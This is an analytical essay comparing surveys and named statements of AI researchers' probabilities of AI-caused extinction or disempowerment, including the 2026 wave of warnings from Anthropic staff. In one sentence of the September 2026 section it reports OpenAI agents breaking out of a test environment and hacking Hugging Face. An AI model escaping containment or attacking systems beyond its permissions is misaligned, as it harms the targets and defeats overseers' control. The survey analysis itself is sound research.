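Non-response might well have raised the median from a true value of 2% or 3% to 5%, but it can't plausibly have made serious worry look common if it was actually rare. Of those who answered the same question, 38% gave a probability of at least 10%. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would still be about 23%. For the true share to be 5%, they would have to be nearly twelve times as likely to respond.

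Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, in which 524 of 2,652 people took part. The median probability they gave for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. The median was 5% in both of AI Impacts' own surveys, in 2016 and 2022.

The 2022 wave gives the critics a little more support. Only 73% of the people who started it finished, compared with 95% in 2023, and the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes was 14%, compared with 9% in 2023. We would expect this if unworried people had dropped out in larger numbers in 2022. AI Impacts invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but this doesn't explain the fall, because respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. However, researchers may have changed their minds during an eventful year, and the median was the same in both waves.

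Demographic differences in who responded seem to be a smaller problem, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would have pulled the result down.

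Self-selection can be much stronger when a survey has no fixed list of people to invite. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, audience members answered an adapted version of the undated extinction question and gave a mean probability of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this figure and ESPAI's 16.2% partly to who chose to attend and partly to differences in population, wording, answer format and date.

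### Whether "5%" means 5%

Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Someone unused to small probabilities might write 5% to mean "very unlikely, but I wouldn't swear to it", and would accept one in ten thousand just as readily if somebody suggested it. Members of the public gave the Forecasting Research Institute far lower figures when it asked for odds rather than percentages, which shows how large the problem could be.

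Grace thinks the effect of the answer format is probably small among her respondents. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%. If 5% stands for a tiny number, then either those higher answers do too, or hardly anyone's true belief lies between that tiny number and 10%, and both seem strange. She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the dramatic effect of the odds format only once, and that nobody has shown that the tiny numbers it produces are closer to what people believe.

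She also argues that people who have thought a lot about the subject have had more chances to compare it with other rare events, so they should give lower numbers if 5% were a beginner's mistake. Instead, they give similar or somewhat higher numbers. But people who find a danger likely also tend to think about it more, which weakens her argument.

AI researchers are more comfortable with numbers than most people, but they still make mistakes. In the questions about dates, AI Impacts had to discard answers from about 200 of 2,752 people (about 7%) because the probability they gave for reaching a milestone by a given year fell for later years. Such answers are logically inconsistent, however uncertain the respondent is about AI.

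The median is probably best read as "small, but too large to ignore", with the exact figure carrying little information. The mean is less trustworthy because some people say 50% when they have no idea. If one respondent in ten did so, those answers alone would contribute five of the mean's 16.2 percentage points. AI Impacts could test the effect of answer format by asking half of its next respondents for a percentage and half for odds of one in some number.

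The 5% may also cover outcomes other than extinction, which Grace lists among the survey's real weaknesses. Some respondents mentioned such outcomes in their written comments, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability they gave. A newspaper that reports "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" has therefore probably overstated what the median respondent believes, even if that respondent was honest and good with numbers.

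### Three percent and five percent

A survey by a team at University College London seems to contradict all this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" represented the field. They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. About 3% named existential risk. The team's account of the survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

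A person's greatest worry is a poor guide to how likely they think other outcomes are. A researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely and a flood of disinformation is almost certain can name disinformation as their greatest worry without contradiction. If all 4,000 respondents thought like this, none would name existential risk, but their median probability of extinction would still be 5%.

ESPAI's respondents showed much the same pattern when AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose makers had set its goals wrongly came seventh.

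The 3% is still informative. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, yet hardly any researchers put extinction first. This must be partly because people don't rank their worries by multiplying harm by probability; many people who think nuclear war is quite possible worry more about their rent. Some of the 5% is also presumably disempowerment, which needn't kill anyone. But many researchers who would answer "5%" may not believe it in the way they believe that deepfakes will cause trouble.

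A numerical question about extinction suggests the idea to respondents, as van Erven and Dietterich complained, while an open question elicits whatever comes to mind most easily. A researcher who names one worry in response to an open question may have left out another that he considers nearly as bad.

AI Impacts also criticizes the London survey because only 4% of the people invited responded, compared with 15% for ESPAI, and because the team apparently excluded about a fifth of the completed answers. Grace is defending her own survey here, but a 4% response rate leaves a lot of room for selection bias, though nobody knows which direction it would skew the results.

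### Other surveys and other thresholds

Some surveys have asked whether researchers take catastrophe seriously, without asking for a probability. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who find the subject unconvincing may not bother to read about it.

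Other surveys cover catastrophes much less severe than extinction. In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Many people might survive such a war, and "plausible" could mean any probability from 1% upwards.

The Delphi study of 272 experts behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a still lower threshold for "catastrophic", which a disaster could meet while leaving nearly everyone alive. For that reason alone, its probabilities of catastrophe should be higher than ESPAI's. Participants in a Delphi study usually answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and then have a chance to revise. Their final answers are therefore closer to all-things-considered views than to independent impressions, and will tend to agree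 more than answers people give alone. The experts also judged how exposed different groups are to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, which has little to do with p(doom).

The newest survey concerns policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in early November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Alarm may have risen sharply in those three years, but these results don't establish that, because the questions differ and support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the risk at 3% may think that enough to justify a pause, while another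 who puts it at 50% may oppose one because he expects other countries to carry on.

### What anonymity leaves in place

AI Impacts emailed each person a private link and told recipients that it would anonymise the results. Strictly speaking, this is confidentiality rather than anonymity, since an organiser who sends out private links and payments may be able to connect an answer with a name. The difference probably doesn't matter to most respondents, because their colleagues, employers and reporters won't see their answers.

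Anonymity removes most of the reputational motives for researchers to shade their stated probabilities, and there is some evidence that AI researchers have such motives. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher who said at a conference that she put the probability of catastrophe at 40% could expect many of her colleagues to suspect that she was confused.

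Respondents to an anonymous survey can still want to influence headlines, but one person can't do much. Changing one answer from 5% to 100% on the undated extinction question would raise the mean of 1,321 answers by 0.07 percentage points and almost certainly not change the median. If fifty people made the same change, the mean would rise by 3.6 points, and the median would probably move from 5% to 10% because answers bunch at those two values.

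Anonymity also doesn't stop respondents from repeating a number they have read. Newspapers have reported the 5% median widely, and a researcher who has barely thought about the question might honestly give the figure she remembers. That would help explain why, in 2023, respondents who had thought little about it gave the same median as everyone else. It can't explain the 2016 median for extremely bad outcomes, which was also 5%, because those respondents had no earlier wave to copy.

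ESPAI can show whether a publicly stated probability is unusual among AI researchers. A researcher who tells a journalist that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment is close to the middle of the anonymous answers, so the number alone is no reason to suspect him of exaggerating or understating the risk. But the survey can't show whether he believes the number he gave, because AI Impacts has collected no named answers from the same pool to compare with the anonymous ones.

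AI Impacts is well placed to make that comparison because it already assigns questions to people at random and has tested payment on random groups of about 1,000 addresses. For this comparison, it would have to invite about 2,500 people to each group. Detecting a five-point shift might take roughly 370 answers per group, and at a 15% response rate, 1,000 invitations would yield only about 150.

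## Anonymous and named estimates within the AI safety field compared

The closest thing to a direct comparison of named and anonymous estimates comes from people who work on AI safety, a much smaller group than the one AI Impacts surveys. In spring 2021, some of them argued online about whether they were stating lower probabilities in public than they believed, and one ran a survey to find out.

### An argument about 5%

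Carlsmith (2021), in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, put the chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, objected that this meant being 95% sure that no such catastrophe would happen. He also complained that effective altruists had a habit of "low-balling" the danger in print. In 2017, for example, the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at 1% to 10%, and Bensinger believed that most specialists would have given a higher figure.

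In his account, someone starts with a reasonable sense of the danger, worries that quoting 25% or 70% will make them "look like a crackpot", and looks for a way to justify a number between 1% and 10%. They can then say that disaster is unlikely but well worth preventing. Someone who looks for reasons to believe a lower number may end up believing it, and would then give the same number anonymously, so this isn't quite shading.

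Carlsmith replied that he had tried to avoid erring in either direction, and that people can also inflate an estimate for the sake of caution. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, with extremes of 0.1% under his most optimistic assumptions and 40% under his least optimistic. He had consulted several specialists, and those outside MIRI seemed less worried than Bensinger supposed.

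Bensinger had made a prediction in 2017 that could settle this last point. He thought at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of the future's value because of unsolved technical safety problems. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, asked whether he would like to bet on it, and Bensinger decided to ask the researchers.

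### Bensinger's survey

In May 2021 Bensinger sent a short survey to about 117 people at the five organisations and at Open Philanthropy, including some who had recently left OpenAI. He received 44 answers, a response rate of 38%. He asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been", and put the question twice with different causes:

- When the cause was too little technical safety research, the median was 20% and the mean about 30%.
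- When the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

Bensinger's prediction failed. Of the 19 respondents who named one of the five organisations and worked on technical safety or strategy, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on the question about safety research, which he said cast some doubt on his original claim. If the true share had been 80%, a random sample of 19 would have included 11 or fewer only about one time in forty. Among technical researchers alone, the count was 10 of 15, which could easily happen by chance if the true share were 80%.

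Bensinger had overestimated how worried his colleagues were, but at least one well-informed outsider had underestimated it by more. Before publishing the results, Bensinger invited readers to guess them in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021). Michael Aird, who had spent part of the previous year collecting public estimates of existential risk, expected a median of 6% on the question about safety research, less than a third of the actual median. Allowing for MIRI's pessimism, he expected a median of 5% from everyone else, but respondents who named an employer other than MIRI gave a median of 10%.

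### The comment thread

Aird then compared the survey's results with the estimates he had collected. His spreadsheet had nine estimates of catastrophe from AI in May 2020 (Aird, 2020), and a year later there were about 15 to compare. The average from Bensinger's survey ranked roughly fourth highest. Aird found this odd, because the average of 44 people should fall near the middle of a list of individual estimates, and most of the individuals worked at the organisations Bensinger had surveyed. He considered differences in wording, chance, unusually pessimistic respondents and unusually optimistic published estimates, but none of these seemed to him large enough to explain the result.

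Another participant suggested that people feel pressure not to give high probabilities in public for fear of seeming weird. Pessimists might therefore keep quiet or publicly understate their estimates.

Aird replied that anonymous surveys should then produce higher estimates than named ones, but that three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced estimates well below those in Bensinger's. A survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks found a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100. AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine learning researchers found a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. The third survey, in August 2020, was of people working on AI safety and governance. Aird thought that dismissing all three results as noise to keep the theory looked like explaining things after the fact.

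Aird's opponent accepted only the 2020 survey as real counter-evidence, because the 2008 survey was old and machine learning researchers reason differently from people in effective altruism. That seems right, and Aird himself mentions in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) a report that the 2008 survey had just 13 participants. The opponent also suggested that less expert respondents might defer to what they take to be the expert consensus. If experts distort their public estimates, people who honestly defer to them will repeat the distortion even in an anonymous survey.

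Aird's objection also has a gap, because three low anonymous surveys show that Bensinger's was unusually high but not how anonymous estimates compare with named ones. Seven of the nine estimates in the May 2020 version of the spreadsheet came from named people. Those seven ranged from 0.05% to 50%, with a median of about 10%. The 2020 survey's median was also 10%. This comparison shows no difference between named and anonymous estimates, but the seven people were answering such different questions that the match may be a coincidence.

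### Why two anonymous surveys disagreed

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran the August 2020 survey and reported it in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They invited 135 researchers at a dozen organisations, along with some independent ones, and 75 (56%) replied. One of the three reported in the thread that the median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean 23%, with no time limit. For the next fifty years, the median was 5%.

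These numbers should have been higher than Bensinger's, because they covered misuse of AI and wars made worse by it, as well as AI systems that don't do what people intend. When Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to divide up the risk, the median respondent gave about half of it to scenarios involving misaligned AI. So the figure comparable to Bensinger's 30% is probably closer to 5% than to 10%. Respondents to both surveys were told their names would not appear in the results, so fear of public embarrassment can't easily explain a gap this large.

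One explanation is that MIRI staff made up a larger share of Bensinger's respondents. Among people who stated an affiliation, 5 of 27 in his survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. On the question about AI not doing what its deployers intended, the MIRI respondents averaged 80% and those with other stated affiliations 28%. If MIRI's share had been as small as in the 2020 survey, the average among people who stated an affiliation would have fallen from about 37% to 29%, closing more than half of the gap to 23%. The median depends much less on the MIRI respondents and was still 26% among people who named another employer.

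The seventeen respondents to Bensinger's survey who gave no affiliation averaged about 45%, compared with 28% for those who named an employer other than MIRI. We would expect roughly this pattern if being identifiable makes people lower their estimates. But some of the seventeen may have worked at MIRI, and five or six such people would be enough to explain the whole difference. Bensinger had invited twelve MIRI colleagues besides the five who stated their affiliation. For five or six of those twelve to have responded, their response rate would have to be about twice everyone else's, which is plausible because a colleague was asking.

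The answer formats differed too. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of 33 probabilities, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%, while Bensinger left a blank for respondents to fill in. He argued that so many fine steps at the low end suggest to respondents that low answers are normal. He also had to scroll down three pages to find 65%, although he doubted that the order of the options mattered much. The list might have moved someone wavering between 8% and 15%, but it probably didn't move many people from 30% to 10%, since 30% was also an option.

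Definitions probably mattered more. Bensinger never specified how much of the future's value had to be lost, and said in the thread that he would count a loss of a tenth. The philosopher Toby Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for cases where very little is left. One respondent gave 50% for AI not doing what people intended, but called some of this "somewhat vacuous" because it included futures where nobody ever builds advanced AI. The same respondent said the answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. Another gave 56% and would have said 38% if taking the words literally. But an organiser of the 2020 survey suspected that some people's answers were too low because they had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, although the survey defined it more broadly.

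Bensinger raised the possibility that respondents wanted to please him. Anyone who had followed his argument with Carlsmith knew that he thought the risk was high, and the survey went out within days of that argument. He also removed respondents' names from the spreadsheet before publishing it, so at least some of them were anonymous to the public but not to him. If respondents adjusted their estimates to please him, they would have raised them.

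MIRI's share is the only one of these explanations that can be quantified, and it leaves much of the difference unexplained. Some of the rest must come from whom the organisers invited. Clarke and colleagues invited more small groups and more people who mainly worked on something other than advanced AI, and they didn't include OpenAI or DeepMind. But the two surveys were only nine months apart and had four organisations in common, and their medians still differed by a factor of three, although neither published respondents' names. A gap of that size between named and anonymous figures therefore isn't good evidence that people are shading their estimates.

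### People who noticed themselves doing it

The participant who proposed the theory of public pressure had noticed the effect in their own behaviour. They had twice talked to people they thought would be put off by high probabilities, and realised afterwards that they had unintentionally given "uncharacteristically low" numbers. They accepted that anyone's estimates vary from day to day, but thought that a strong drift in one direction pointed to bias.

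The same person had taken part in what was probably the August 2020 survey, and had felt a little uneasy about giving 65% to things they expected many reputable colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their true numbers anyway, and thought the survey was anonymous. This one person therefore lowered their numbers face to face but not on a form, as the respectability motive predicts. The case is weaker evidence about estimates of catastrophe, because the numbers they lowered were for how soon transformative AI would arrive (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), although someone embarrassed by one kind of estimate is likely to be embarrassed by the other.

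They only noticed later, and this matters because people who shade their estimates without realising it will sincerely deny doing so. Counting admissions is therefore a poor way to measure how common shading is. An honest person can also arrive at a low public number by deferring to experts but discounting their views. One employee of 80,000 Hours described being persuaded to a middling-high probability by the arguments of people who know a lot about AI, then lowering it to nearly 5% because of doubts about how such people form their views. The employee recognised that this discounting gives experts a reason to state more extreme numbers, as in Kartik's model.

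### Who gives a public estimate

People may also differ in how willing they are to publish an estimate. When Aird set up his database, he warned that public estimates mostly come from people who are especially concerned about existential risk, and so lean towards pessimism. Bensinger thought that optimists were more likely to publish theirs. Both can be right, because Aird was comparing people who publish estimates with everybody else, and Bensinger was comparing them with their own colleagues.

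Bensinger offered several reasons why optimists within the field might speak first. A scientist who calls a new danger unlikely but worth worrying about sounds sober, while one who calls it likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. Pessimists may fear causing a panic that could lead to careless regulation or even a race to build AI, or being accused of causing one. The further a view is from what people normally assume, the more time its holder must spend answering objections. If the first few people to publish happen to be optimists, others may follow their lead. He also thought that people who consider the world fairly competent tend to be hopeful about both AI and public debate, in which case optimists would publish more often even if no one felt pressured.

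About 15 estimates are too few to distinguish between these possibilities. The estimates are also not fully independent, since Aird notes that many of the people had probably seen one another's figures or talked to one another at length. Some didn't take their own numbers very seriously. One called his 10% "kind of a random number" and said he would give different figures if asked again.

Ryan Carey, commenting on Carlsmith's post after the results came out, saw two camps. The first, at around 3%, included Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours and the 2008 survey. Carey thought a low number protected the credibility of a person's name or field. The second, at around 30%, was the safety researchers, who had chosen their jobs because they were worried. He pointed out that each camp's likely bias favored the answer it gave.

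Max Daniel, another participant, argued that the usual response of marking down safety researchers' figures isn't always correct. If everybody forms beliefs by the same noisy process, the people who join the field will be those who happened to overestimate the risk. But if some people recognise a danger sooner than others, the early joiners may be more accurate than everyone else. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of how good the researchers' judgement is on other questions.

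Who is surveyed can affect the estimates as much as any plausible shading of the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. Non-response bias could have affected both groups' results.

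### The February 2026 survey

The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders produced higher figures than the 2020 one. Its organisers polled attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, an event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The 59 published answers for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%, nine people gave 70% or more, and nobody gave less than 5%. By contrast, in an existential risk forecasting tournament that included subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, about one participant in twenty put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 below one in a million.

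The rise since 2020 could reflect researchers speaking more freely or becoming more frightened as AI improved, but it is hard to tell because the people giving estimates and the outcome they estimated both changed. One attendee put extinction below 10% and most of the risk on disempowerment, which they thought might not even be bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if AIs were in charge but kept many human values.

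The invitation list drew the sharpest criticism. One commenter said the organisers had chosen people partly for agreeing with a cluster of views common in effective altruism, and guessed that this cluster represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for such views. Another critic named five groups outside the cluster, including MIRI, Pause AI campaigners and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. Some of the missing groups are more worried than the average attendee and some are less worried, so the list could have biased the median in either direction.

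Attendees also received essays before the event, and several that the organisers had highlighted argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Critics saw an echo chamber, because the survey then found strong support for such work. The organiser who replied agreed that some people had read the essays before answering, but thought many had probably answered before reading much. The essays were mainly about priorities, so they probably affected answers about where money and effort should go more than estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

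The organisers published only the answers of people who consented, and they acknowledged that this added a further bias. The missing answers are the ones that matter most for studying shading, because people who worry about how their number will look have the most reason to refuse publication, even anonymously. The published answers therefore come from the people least likely to feel pressure to shade their estimates. The missing answers might be unusually high or unusually low, and the organisers didn't report how many there were.

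### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have randomly assigned AI researchers to answer anonymously or by name, or to have collected the same researchers' probabilities of catastrophe both ways. Every comparison so far has been between one group's anonymous answers and another group's public ones, usually to different questions.

Bensinger could run a better test with existing records. He saw the names of at least some of his respondents, and a few of them had probably published their own estimates. He could check whether each of these people gave him a higher estimate than their public one, which would remove the problem of who chooses to speak. There might be only a handful of them, and he would have to allow for differences in wording and changes of mind.

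If the organisers of the 2026 summit kept the answers, they could compare people who allowed publication with people who refused, since everyone answered the same question in the same month. If twenty people refused, the organisers would have a good chance of detecting only a difference of at least 17 or 18 points, so they would probably miss the modest lowering that the participant in the 2021 thread described.

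## What researchers say under their own names

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, usually puts the risk at 10 to 20%. In June 2024, answering questions at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he said he thought the existential threat was more than 50% likely, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He arrived at 10 to 20% by trying to take into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

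The reason he gives for "I don't say that" is that other people disagree with him. He doesn't mention what they would think of him, although the remark sounds like an admission that he shades his estimate. In Aird's terms, his independent impression was above 50% and his all-things-considered view was 10 to 20%, and he explained both. Someone hiding an embarrassing number probably wouldn't announce it on camera, although his audience of AI safety researchers was the least likely to be shocked by it.

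The size of the adjustment is also believable. Suppose Hinton's own figure is 50% and he takes everyone else's to be 5%, the median in AI Impacts' survey. To reach 15%, he would have to give his own judgement a little over a fifth of the weight. That is low for one of the most cited scientists in the field, but it isn't absurd for one person against all the others. However, he needs to know what the others think, and he may not. In the same session he put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, which is wrong according to the website for Yudkowsky's own book. And if his colleagues shade the numbers they give, he is adjusting his own toward distorted figures.

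*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" but omits the 10 to 20% he prefers to give. It correctly labels the quotation as his personal estimate. Journalists tend to give only the lower figure, as Axios did.

It is harder to tell what the 10 to 20% refers to. TechSpot quotes Hinton giving it as the chance that AIs "will take over" and calling it "just a wild guess". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives the same range as his probability of human extinction within three decades. If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, a 10 to 20% chance of takeover implies only a 2.5 to 5% chance of extinction. Two weeks before the METR session, Hinton had told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that there was a 50-50 chance of AI outsmarting humanity. That should be at least as likely as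 AI destroying humanity, unless he had different dates in mind or was counting disasters that people cause with AI. His numbers are probably best read as imprecise expressions of sincere, serious worry.

Hinton's job may have affected what he said publicly, too. In March 2023, when he still worked at Google, a CBS interviewer asked him for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity. He put it somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added, "it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). Within two months he had left Google so that he could speak more freely, and he later began giving numbers. Leaving Google may explain some of the difference, but he was also changing his mind that spring about how soon AI would match people, so some of it may be a change of belief.

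### Three people, several questions

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, said in 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Those numbers multiply to more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else, perhaps the chance that humanity would fend off the attack. His figure includes deliberate misuse by people, which estimates of AI takeover leave out.

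Dario Amodei has much more at stake in what he says, because he runs Anthropic. In September 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without saying how badly. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* presented this as a 25% chance that AI could threaten "job losses and security risks", which is a much milder concern. The following May his co-founder Jack Clark spoke of a "non-zero chance" that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. "Non-zero" is truthful whether the speaker believes the chance is 25% or one in a million. Senior people at Anthropic could use such phrases to soften what they say in public without stating a false number.

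Paul Christiano defines his outcomes more carefully than most, but even his statements are difficult to compare. In spring 2023 he gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*). In a blog post that same spring, he gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, with or without a takeover.

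In September 2026 Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, and this time he gave no probability. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects "we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

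A company director has good reasons to avoid giving a percentage for AI catastrophe. Christiano's new statement is still fairly strong, because "I expect" ordinarily means more than 50%. But it is conditional on companies building superintelligence without better safety methods, and he didn't say how likely he thought that was, so we can't tell whether his overall probability went up or down.

### September 2026

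On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked there for four months, and at OpenAI before that. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had already broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a call for caution two days before Coxon posted.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Coxon, who wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He denied that this was a marketing stunt. If anything, he said, many executives and senior researchers understate their fears in public. He said they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

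Evan Hubinger, who is still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote that he personally thinks the chance that AI kills all humans is ">10% within the next decade", and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. He gave no number, but said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

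Researchers from other companies also spoke out over the next few days. Common Dreams presented several of them as supporting Coxon's warning, but their concerns differed. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly, which needn't mean extinction. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, formerly of DeepMind, was worried about a few companies holding too much power.

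At the end of the month, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, released video testimonies by current and former employees of AI companies. In one, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, also took part. In mid-October he gave a probability of 50% if somebody creates superintelligence.

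Hubinger and Nanda both gave a lower bound, "more than 10%". That is true whether the speaker believes 11% or 60%, so it lets a worried person sound alarming and moderate at once. Neither man has been shown to believe a much higher number, but listing them in a table at exactly 10% probably understates their views.

### What reporters left out

Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low". Gaydio reported that he was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself, which he said "is happening faster than we thought". PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) and a BBC story republished by Nairobi Law Monthly included the remark about present models. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*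 (2026) gave the 10% figure without it.

The omission makes Hubinger appear to contradict his employer. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from its models as low in an August safety report, though with less confidence than before. Hubinger's full statement is compatible with that report because he was talking about systems that don't exist yet. Coxon drew the same distinction between today's systems and future ones, according to Gonzales (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

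Nolan also quotes Marks incompletely, including his words on human extinction but stopping just before "or similarly bad outcomes". Nolan does report that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity, which Axios left out. Nolan describes Hubinger's figure as close to the 10% median that AI Impacts found in 2022 for humanity losing control of AI. But that survey question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, whereas Hubinger was talking about everybody dying within ten years, so he is a good deal more pessimistic than the typical respondent.

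Some reporters made the claims milder. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) turned "more than 10%" into a "non-zero chance". Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), changed "the people building AI" to "some working on AI development" and "kill us all" to "threaten human life". Perhaps the AP was being careful, since Coxon couldn't speak for everyone who builds AI. Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee, which matters because he still worked at Anthropic and might have lost his job over the statement.

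### The marketing explanation

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as AI companies rushed to go public. The timing fits her suggestion, since Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, with a listing possible by mid-October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Investors will take a warning that a company's future products might overpower humanity as evidence that the products work. Critics add that frightened governments may write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Anthropic also benefits from such talk because it has always presented itself as the developer that takes the danger most seriously.

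A company could hire people who are sincerely afraid, let them talk when fear is useful, and have its lawyers restrain them when it isn't. The public would hear only honest statements, but the company would have chosen which ones. Evidence that Hubinger or Marks is sincere doesn't rule this out, and I know of no good evidence on how Anthropic decides what its staff may post.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found signs of coordination, though not by Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal had Coxon's story before he posted it, and Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety campaigners to spread it. Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert grants that this looks like a well-run media campaign, but he thinks that it was mostly opportunism, that nobody expected the post to spread so far, and that Coxon meant what he wrote. Lambert's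 account is useful here because he disagrees with Coxon and considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

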